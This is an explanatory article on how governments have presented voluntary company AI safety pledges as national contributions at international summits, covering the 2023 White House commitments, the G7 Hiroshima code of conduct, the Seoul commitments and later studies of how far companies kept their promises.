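# Governments presenting company AI pledges as national contributions at international summits

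## Company pledges, government obligations and the AI summits

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly presented company pledges at international meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) as among the achievements of their own country or the host. A company pledge is a public promise about how a firm will develop or release its AI. Most of these pledges concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Breaking a pledge carries no legal penalty in itself. Officials and lawyers often call these pledges "voluntary commitments".

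A typical announcement came on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul. According to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the two governments "have secured commitment from 16 global AI tech companies". Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, spoke of "concrete progress". Perhaps it was, but the announcement gives much more detail about what the companies will do than about what Britain and Korea will do. Governments at a summit are normally expected to speak for their own states. When a government offers a company's promise instead, this raises the question of what it has contributed and what the other governments have received.

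### What a government can say about testing

A government that wants to assure others that AI models will be tested before release can say that it will test them itself, that it will make its companies test them, or that its companies have promised to test them. Governments have used some version of all three since 2023. These statements are easy to confuse in a headline, but they differ in whom they bind, to whom, and who can complain if the testing never happens.

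At the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a group of governments set out plans to test new AI models. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, complained that only the companies building new models were testing them, and said that governments and companies would now work together on testing before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the text behind the speech, lists leaders from ten countries and the European Union (EU) alongside ten AI companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately). In it, the governments "plan" to invest in public testing capability and to share results, where they safely can, with the countries where a model will be in use. The UK offered its new AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, "as its contribution". This is a national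 contribution in the plainest sense, because a government can build and run such an institute.

The Bletchley text is a political commitment between governments, meaning that they agreed to it but it has no legal force. If the British institute had never tested anything, another government could have raised the matter at the next summit and members of parliament could have pressed a minister about it, but nobody could have sued on the basis of the text.

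Governments need access to a model to test it, and the Bletchley text gave them no right to that access. Four major developers agreed at the summit to open their systems for testing before release, but three had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to Politico reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The governments' commitment to test models therefore rested partly on the companies' promise to allow it, and when the companies were slow, the text gave the British government no legal means to hurry them.

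A government that promises to make its companies test their models needs a law to do so, and the EU comes closest to having one. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, models powerful enough to do harm on a large scale across the EU market) to evaluate those models. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out what goes wrong. The Act's preamble adds that providers should do this in particular before a model first goes on the market. The Act applies to any firm that puts such a model on the EU market, including firms with headquarters elsewhere.

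The company owes this duty to a regulator. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the European Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the furthest-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

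The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three ways to complain. People who work with AI providers can use a whistleblower tool, and firms that build products on another company's model have their own channel. Any person or company can use a more general complaint tool, but it covers providers of AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. A complaint about a skipped model test would therefore most likely come from an insider or a business customer.

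By passing the AI Act, the EU promised nothing to other governments. If it amended Article 55, Japan or Brazil would have no claim under the Act. A state owes other states the regulation of companies only under a treaty. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is such a treaty, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Article 3 obliges each party to address the risks that arise from private actors' use of AI. In declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU recalls that duty and Ukraine states that it will take "other appropriate measures" towards private entities. A duty to address risks is much less specific than a duty to test a particular model before a particular date, but it is a state obligation, and the other parties can hold a government to it.

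In Seoul, the British and Korean governments announced that AI companies had promised to test their models. AGORA's archive of AI governance documents includes the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies undertake, among other things, to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. These commitments are voluntary and place no obligations on the governments.

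It is less clear to whom the companies are bound. The two governments announce the list and are not mentioned again. The companies commit to telling the public what they have done and to sharing more sensitive detail with "trusted actors", which can include a company's home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For most of the sixteen, that was neither of the two governments that announced the list. Naver and Samsung Electronics are Korean, and none of the sixteen is British unless Google DeepMind is counted separately from its parent. If a company skips a test, anyone may criticise it publicly, but the text names no body to receive complaints. A company may also change its approach to meeting the commitments if it explains the change publicly.

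A pledge can still be useful. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said in the same British press release that he expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That seems right, because it is easier to criticise a firm for missing a standard that it accepted in writing. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, also welcomed the pledge but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. A pledge and a law can also apply to the same company. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, as Lawfare notes, but the AI Act's duties apply to them whether or not they sign. A list of signatories is therefore not very informative unless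 the reader also knows whether a law backs the pledge.

### The texts that summits produce

A treaty is the strongest and rarest text that a summit can produce. On 16 July 2026, the day before Shanghai's annual AI conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement there to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A treaty binds the states that join it, but it can still demand less of companies than a voluntary text does. The ministry describes an intergovernmental organisation, its aims and its headquarters, and mentions no duty on AI developers.

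Far more often, governments issue a political declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), issued at the first summit, 28 countries and the EU "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", frequently adding "as appropriate". They place a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI, and encourage all relevant actors to be transparent about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration does not require anyone to act by a set date. Such wording can still be useful. Stan (2026) observes in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the G20 group of large economies cannot compel anyone, but national governments cite the language it agrees on when they act at home.

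The host may also publish a chair's statement, which is its own account of what the participants agreed. These statements need careful reading, because two from the same summit can give rather different impressions of how much was agreed. In the chair's summary of the Bletchley summit, the UK government (2023) reported that a number of countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In its longer, more mildly worded statement on the testing session, the governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations take place.

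Governments can instead write a code addressed to companies. The main example is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from October 2023. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies and the EU, wrote it as "voluntary guidance" for developers to follow while governments worked on fuller regulation. The code also covers testing before release. Several passages begin "organizations commit to", although governments wrote the document and no company signed it. The leaders seem to have noticed this gap, since in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) they called on developers to commit to applying the code.

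A list of company signatories, like the one from Seoul, is hard to classify. The UK government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as "Guidance", but it published its Bletchley texts as policy papers. AGORA lists the commitments as proposed by a private company and not enacted. Companies can also join later, and the UK government had added more names by February 2025.

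A single summit can turn out several of these at once, with different parties to each. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, sorts out who agreed to what:

| Text from the Seoul summit | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU |
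| Statement of Intent on AI Safety Science | the same 10 countries and the EU |
| Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |

China is on none of the government lists, but a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, is on the company list, so it would be false to say that China signed at Seoul. Not all governments counted the company pledge among the summit's formal results. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists three outcome documents, all agreed between governments.

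### The meetings

The AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi form a series, and each host chooses its own emphasis. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the theme moved from safety to "action" in Paris and then to adoption and development in New Delhi, and Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The G7 and the G20 are older groups of governments that took up AI among many other issues.

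The World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai is an industry fair with a diplomatic meeting attached. More than 1,100 companies came in 2026, and about 80 countries and international organisations sent representatives to the diplomatic meeting, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The G20 Research Group's *Road to the 2026 Miami Summit* (2026) lists a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in September, and the leaders will meet in Miami in mid-December, according to Ceballos's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

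| Date | Meeting |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process, under Japan's presidency |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, UK |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the UK, largely online |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| 26–28 July 2025 | WAIC and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, Shanghai |
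| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| 17–20 July 2026 | WAIC and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, Shanghai |
| 1–2 September 2026 | G20 innovation ministers, Chapel Hill, North Carolina |
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 leaders' summit, Miami |

### Five questions for each case

Company pledges reach these meetings by different routes, and the same five questions help in telling them apart.

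1. *Who drafted the pledge?* Authorship is often murky. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, said that companies had established the Seoul commitments "in collaboration with" the two governments, which leaves open who held the pen.

2. *Who signed it?* A company's home country matters here, because a government usually has more power over firms based on its own territory than over foreign ones. So does the absence of a signature.

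3. *Who announced it, and in what words?* A government that "secured" a promise is claiming credit for it. One that "welcomes" a promise claims less, and one that "calls on" companies to make a promise does not yet have it.

4. *What did the government itself undertake at the same time?* Sometimes there is a real answer, such as the British institute at Bletchley. The G7 governments, for their part, committed themselves in the Hiroshima Code to propose ways of monitoring whether companies follow it.

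5. *What happened afterwards?* This covers whether the companies did what they had promised, whether anybody was in a position to check, and whether the government later turned the promise into law or let it lapse. Timing matters a good deal. Politico's report on the missing access came less than six months after Bletchley, so it is evidence of delay, and on its own it cannot settle whether the companies opened their models later.

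## The White House commitments of 2023 and the G7 code of conduct

The United States was taking company pledges abroad ten months before the Seoul summit. On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced that seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. Within days two members of Biden's cabinet wrote about carrying the commitments into the G7. In October the G7 published its code of conduct, which repeats several sentences from the commitments almost word for word.

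### Eight promises under three headings

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the pledge in about three pages and groups the promises under safety, security and trust.

Under safety, the companies committed to internal and external adversarial testing, or "red-teaming", of their major new models. Testers were to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias. The companies also promised to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, through a forum they would set up or join.

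On security, the companies promised to restrict unreleased model weights to staff who needed access, store them securely and run a programme to detect insider threats. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. The companies also promised bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses.

The remaining four commitments concern trust. The companies would develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant new model that covers its limitations and safety test results. They would also prioritize research on societal risks and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

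Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can find out whether a company published a report on a new model, but it is hard to know what would count as breaking a promise of "advancing privacy".

Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than any released at the time of the announcement, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended all the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

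It is unclear who drafted the commitments. Fortune (2023) described the safeguards as brokered by the administration. The White House said both that it had "secured" the commitments and that the companies had "chosen" to make them. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so at least four of the seven companies had been talking to the White House for more than two months. Fortune also noted that some of the commitments call for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing.

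The pledge still carried some legal risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, found no enforcement terms in it but pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The commission can act against deceptive business practices and has treated some broken public promises as deceptive. Any penalty would be for misleading the public, and the decision to pursue it would rest with an American agency, not with a foreign government that had relied on the pledge.

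In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Not all of them were American, since Cohere is based in Toronto. For this round, the White House changed which models the commitments covered, from those stronger than the industry's best to those stronger than the signing company's own best. That was sensible, because a firm like Salesforce might never build a model more powerful than OpenAI's, and its promises about models would then have covered nothing. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product, bringing the total to sixteen.

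### How Washington used the pledges abroad

The plan to take the commitments abroad was there from the start, as the introduction to the July text includes a promise to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Three days later, by the date given in Akin Gump's *Secretaries Blinken and Raimondo Call for Multilateral Cooperation on Addressing AI* (2023), Secretary of State Blinken and Secretary of Commerce Raimondo published *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*. They listed the company commitments among the actions that "we have already taken" and said that the United States would work through the G7 "to expand and internationalise these commitments".

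They wrote that G7 action could inform a code for "private actors and governments", along with common regulatory principles for states. The October code is narrower and is for organisations that develop AI. It contains a reminder that states must respect human rights law, but no common principles for regulators.

When the second group of companies signed, the White House said it had consulted twenty governments in developing the commitments. They were the other six G7 countries; the Netherlands, Israel and the United Arab Emirates; Brazil, Chile and Mexico; Kenya and Nigeria; and India, South Korea, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. The list does not include China or the European Commission, which takes part in the G7 on the EU's behalf. The same announcement presented the commitments as a complement to Japan's G7 process, Britain's upcoming summit, and India's chairmanship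 of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group.

Listing the countries consulted makes a domestic announcement look like diplomacy. The consultations may have been real diplomacy, but the release does not indicate what Kenya or Chile was asked, how they answered, or whether the text changed as a result.

After the G7 issued its code, American officials described it as partly their own work. Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for technology policy, told senators on 15 November 2023 that the code "draws heavily from the voluntary commitments". His prepared statement, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), adds that the department was trying to get more companies around the world to sign up to both the American commitments and the code. *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance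 and Trust*, written from the American government's perspective, goes further, saying that the United States "internationalized and expanded on" the commitments through the G7. A U.S. Department of State speech of September 2024 also listed the companies' commitments first and the G7 code next, and presented them as progress by "the United States and our partners".

### From ten principles to a code

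G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, two months before the White House announcement. Its working group was to deal with issues that RTÉ summarised as running from copyright to disinformation. According to *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, in its statements that spring the G7 showed more concern about harmful content and its effect on rights and freedoms than about risks inherent in AI systems, such as their unpredictability.

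On 7 September, the G7 digital ministers (2023) met online, committed to developing a code, and gave a first draft list of ten principles that it "could include". Six of the ten resemble headings in the White House list, down to phrases such as "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". The ministers said they were still considering copyright and data protection.

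Between September and the end of October, the G7 code gained an eleventh item, on personal data and intellectual property. The ministers had mentioned safety measures before deployment, but the final version called for developers to identify and reduce risks across a system's whole life. It also added incident reports to the provisions on information sharing and the words "where technically feasible" to those on watermarking. The governments settled the text while Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was visiting Washington and New York, according to Table.Media's *G7 agrees on code of conduct for AI* (2023). The leaders published it on 30 October and told their ministers to complete a wider framework by the end of the year.

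The ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed that framework on 1 December. It has four parts: an OECD report on generative AI, a set of guiding principles, the code, and joint projects on topics such as labelling AI-generated content. The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a group of mostly rich countries that does much of the G7's technical work. The principles apply the code's eleven headings to everyone who builds or uses AI and add a twelfth on digital literacy and responsible use. The ministers also planned a website listing the organisations that had committed to the code. They called the result the "first successful international framework" of its kind and proof that democracies could act quickly.

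### What the G7 kept and what it changed

Each of the eight White House promises has a counterpart among the code's eleven actions.

| White House promise, July 2023 | G7 action, October 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team major new models, inside and outside the firm | 1 | Carried over and widened to testing throughout a system's life; nuclear risks, critical infrastructure and threats to democracy added. Softened: attention to the listed risks "as appropriate" |
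| Work toward sharing risk information, through a forum | 4 | Carried over; incident reporting added. Dropped: the American standards framework given as an example |
| Protect unreleased weights | 6 | Insider threat wording carried over nearly verbatim; algorithms, servers and datasets added. Softened: limiting access to weights becomes an example |
| Set up bounties or prizes for reported flaws | 2 | Softened: developers "are encouraged to consider" them. Added: monitoring for misuse after release |
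| Develop watermarks or provenance marks for sound and images | 7 | Widened to AI-generated content in general. Softened: "where technically feasible" |
| Publish a report on each significant new model | 3 | Carried over, and hardened with human rights risks and a call to keep reports up to date |
| Research societal risks; empower trust and safety teams | 8 | Research carried over and widened to disinformation, copyright and democratic values. Dropped: trust and safety teams |
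| Build AI for society's greatest challenges | 9 | Carried over; linked to the UN's development goals |
| No counterpart | 5 | Added: adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management |
| A passing promise to work with standards bodies | 10 | Added as an action of its own: develop and use international technical standards |
| A general promise to advance privacy | 11 | Added: data quality, personal data and intellectual property |
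| Only models above the current frontier | Whole code | Dropped: the code covers "the most advanced AI systems", with no threshold |
| In force until regulation arrives | Whole code | Carried over: developers should follow it while governments work on fuller rules |

The G7 code is stricter than the White House list mainly in breadth. It covers more risks, more stages of a system's life and more kinds of information to report, but its verbs are weaker. Companies that had "committed" to bounties in July could merely consider them under the October code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, suggest that the G7 left "advanced AI systems" loosely defined so that the term could keep up with the technology. That is plausible, but the loose definition also lets a company decide that its model is not advanced enough to count.

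Companies had signed the White House commitments but did not sign the G7 code, so a company that ignored the code broke no promise of its own unless it had separately endorsed it.

### How much of the likeness is American influence

Some of the matching sentences are too specific to be a coincidence. Both texts note, in the item on testing for hacking capabilities, that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". Both say that insider threat programmes should match the protection companies give their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", and that a watermark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user.

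The code also contains the phrase "Organizations making these commitments", which is odd in a text without signatories. The phrase would be natural in a list of company pledges, and the corresponding passage of the White House text opens with "companies making this commitment". Whoever drafted that part of the code was probably working from a pledge and did not fully adapt the wording.

The timing (less than seven weeks from the White House announcement to the ministers' ten principles) and the stated American plan add to the evidence, making a strong case that the White House commitments influenced the G7 code. Inflection AI, one of the signatories of those commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* on the day of the code's release that it "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House".

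The code also shows other influences. Japan started and chaired the process and set its first agenda, and the passages on copyright and disinformation reflect that agenda rather than anything in the July list. The code repeatedly uses "placement on the market", a term from EU product law that does not appear in the White House text. The European Commission had also been working on a voluntary code with Washington before the pledges existed. At the end of May 2023, Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice president, said after a meeting with Blinken in Sweden that a draft would be ready within weeks, Fox News reported. If that draft existed by June, the White House list and the G7 code may both be based on it.

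The OECD supplied the report on which ministers based their discussion, and the code is expressly meant to build on the OECD's AI principles of 2019. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* argues more broadly that the code aligns closely with existing policies in all the G7 countries, including a Canadian voluntary code and Japanese and British guidance. That is a good explanation for the G7's choice of subjects but a poor one for the identical sentences about trade secrets. The OECD drafted its report in July and August, so its staff could have read the American list too.

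The companies' influence is the hardest to trace. Bug bounties and insider threat programmes were established practice in the technology industry, and companies negotiating over their own promises would presumably have offered what they already did or could easily do. Some of the apparent American influence on the G7 may therefore have come from the companies, through Washington. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* describes roughly this relationship, in which the companies had made a proposal that governments could accept with "material modification". Its models for enforcement were the G7's money laundering task force and the committee that sets capital rules for banks, whose standards are formally voluntary but carry consequences for those who ignore them. The G7 modified the substance of the proposal but added no consequences for ignoring it.

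The White House list, or a similar earlier text, probably supplied the detailed wording for most of the eight overlapping actions, and the other governments probably supplied the three new ones and much of the widening. Dated drafts could settle this. If the sentence about trade secrets appears in a G7 or US–EU draft from June 2023, the White House and the G7 were drawing on a common source. If it enters the G7 papers only after 21 July, the G7 borrowed it from the White House. The twenty governments' replies to the American consultation could also help trace the wording, since Japan or Britain may have suggested language that later reached the G7 through the American text. The companies' own edits to the White House text would show which promises they had proposed and which they had merely accepted.

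### The executive order and its fate

The United States also took action itself. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 code appeared, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. The order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies, set many of them to work on standards and guidance for AI. It also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Fick told the senators that the order was the "natural next step" after the company pledges.

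For a foreign government, the executive order's reporting rule was a better American contribution than the pledges, because companies had to comply with it and send their reports to a federal department. But no other country had a claim under the order, a weakness it shared with the EU AI Act. A new president could also cancel the order with a signature, which is not true of the Act, and President Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

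The pledges of sixteen companies outlasted the obligations that the American government had imposed as a follow-up. The government could not cancel the companies' pledges, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that they were "not undone" when the order was revoked. Under the July wording, they remain in effect until regulation replaces them. The order's reporting rule had been the closest thing to such regulation at the federal level.

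It is unclear what force the 2023 commitments still have. They are on an archived White House website, under a notice that the material is "frozen in time". The administration that collected them set up no body to monitor them, so its successor had none to close down. The White House next collected company promises in the accord of September 2026, under a different administration.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

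Wang and colleagues tried to measure this by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. One indicator is whether a company has an insider threat detection programme. They scored all sixteen signatories on every indicator, giving a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

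The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.3. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. A promise to guard model weights was unlikely to produce much from a company that mostly does not develop models.

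Even so, the result in the weakest area, protecting model weights, is worrying: eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, and the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because their agreements gave the American AI safety institute access to their models. Half the companies scored zero on bounties for reported flaws.

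High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on watermarking, but half of them earned points without doing anything, because they made no models that produce sound or images. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9 percent, still the best result on any commitment. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received a point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

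A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Apart from promising to publish reports on new models, the companies had never agreed to disclose what they did, and there are good reasons not to describe in detail how a company guards model weights. The study also cannot measure how much the pledge changed, because there is no record of what the companies would have done without it. OpenAI might have scored 83 percent without signing. An earlier, smaller check by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the first seven companies about their progress after a year and heard back from six, reached broadly similar conclusions. It found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information or public reporting.

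The missing evidence is itself a problem for a government that had received these pledges as America's contribution. Wang and colleagues call the lack of any monitoring mechanism a "key design flaw". They recommend more precise promises, matched to what each company does, and a public report from each signatory after, say, six months.

### Reporting to the OECD

The G7 governments kept their promise on monitoring, but took more than fifteen months to do so. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the ministers undertook in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, to find tools for monitoring how organisations apply the code, and then asked the OECD to develop them. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer. The OECD launched the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

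Participating organisations answer questions on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems, govern themselves and mark AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* records the OECD's warning that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD also states that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. The G7's monitoring tool therefore relies on companies to describe themselves in a common format. That format, which the White House list never had, makes comparison easier, but companies can still leave out awkward facts.

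Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, said at the launch that they would report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The OECD published the first reports in April 2025, and its *A milestone in international AI transparency* puts the number of reporting organisations at 19. One of the reports came from a preparatory school. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, names 17 of the 19 organisations. Seven of the 17 are Japanese firms, including NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank. Five had signed the White House commitments: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Amazon and Meta are not on the list, but either could be one of the two organisations it doesn't name.

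The mixture of companies is odd for a code about the most advanced AI systems. The Japanese turnout suggests that a government's attachment to a process can matter more than the text, since Japan had the most at stake in the Hiroshima name and no other country, except perhaps the United States, had as many companies come forward.

The OECD published its analysis of the first reports in September 2025. It found that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure (Zawya, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, 2025). Many were using more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI-assisted tools (EACCNY, *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*). These findings rest on voluntary self-reports. Firms with poor practices had good reason not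 to file, so the reports reflect good practice among participating firms better than they reflect the industry as a whole.

Participation then grew slowly. CAIDP counted 25 organisations by 4 May 2026, six more than the OECD had announced a year earlier. The OECD responded with a streamlined second version of the reporting framework, launched on 2 June 2026 and aimed partly at small and medium-sized firms. It also invited organisations to update their reports every year. Organisations had until 1 September to be included in the next review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD has since begun a series of articles on the new submissions. The second, *Governing agentic AI*, covers AI systems that act on their own.

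A simpler form will probably bring in more reports, but mostly from organisations that were never the code's main focus. Reports from another fifty small firms would do little to reassure a government worried about frontier AI. Reports from the few leading developers that have not filed would reassure it more, as would some outside check on existing reports.

### What the G7 has done with the code since

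Successive G7 presidencies have kept using the code, but for different purposes. In June 2025, under Canada's presidency, the leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity with a roadmap for getting businesses to adopt AI, and cited the Hiroshima process as a way "to foster trust". The discussions mostly left out the governance of leading models, as Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* complained. That December, the digital ministers noted their interest in the "continued uptake" of the reporting framework and asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand. When the streamlined framework appeared under France's presidency, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, promoted it by saying that sharing practices would contribute to the adoption of AI in firms of all sizes (OECD, 2026).

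Governments wrote the G7 code to restrain developers, but it has also become a way to reassure the developers' customers. The two purposes can coexist, since buyers want to know that a product is safe, but each requires different evidence. A hospital choosing software may be content with a well-organised description of a supplier's policies, while a government worried about weapons or large-scale hacking needs to know what the tests found.

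Japan has gathered support for the Hiroshima process well beyond the G7. The Friends Group it launched in May 2024 began with 49 countries and regions and had 66 by March 2026, when it met in Tokyo and announced an action plan. There is also a Partners' Community of 38 organisations, many of them companies. Countries that join the Friends Group commit to supporting the process in general terms, but gain no new power over companies, whether or not those companies file reports. CAIDP, though a member of the Partners' Community, told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged the leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

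The G7 has not done that, but frontier AI is back on its agenda. On 20 October 2026, its digital and technology ministers met online to discuss AI security and the protection of young people, and the chair issued a statement on AI security. The statement includes the option of setting up a high-level group of specialists on frontier AI, according to a report from Japan, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

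## The company signatories at the Seoul summit of 2024

In September 2023 the British government asked seven AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. They were the same companies that had signed the White House commitments in July, except that Britain asked Google DeepMind instead of its parent, Google. Much of what Britain asked for reappeared eight months later in the pledge it announced with South Korea in Seoul.

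### Answers to a British request

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas for the companies to cover, including testing, protection of model weights and checks on training data. The most demanding is "responsible capability scaling". A company that practises it decides in advance which dangers to watch for, whom to notify if they appear, and how dangerous a model must become before work on it slows or stops. Companies now usually set this out in a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers they test their models for and the steps they will take if a model crosses a set threshold.

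The companies' policies appeared on 27 October 2023. The UK government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names six companies, while the government's page of policies also includes a seventh, Inflection. The government had asked seven companies for their policies, according to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, so Inflection probably answered late.

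On the same day, the government published its own list of recommended practices, with a note that they were not "government policy that must be enacted". It had not committed to requiring these practices or the ones the companies said they followed.

In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared documents from six of the companies with the British government's list of 42 recommended practices. Fifteen researchers gave each company zero, one or two points per practice, and at least two people checked every score. Anthropic earned 82 percent of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75 each, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48. The scores measure only how well each document matched the list, which the company may not have seen before writing. The reviewers thought Anthropic, for instance,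 had lost points by misreading the question about data.

The most important result for Seoul was that only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's.

### Three outcomes and a deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. In the text that AGORA archived, each company promises to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Only Anthropic had published such a framework before the Bletchley summit. The promise was easier to check than most of the White House promises, since anyone could look for a company's framework when the Paris summit opened.

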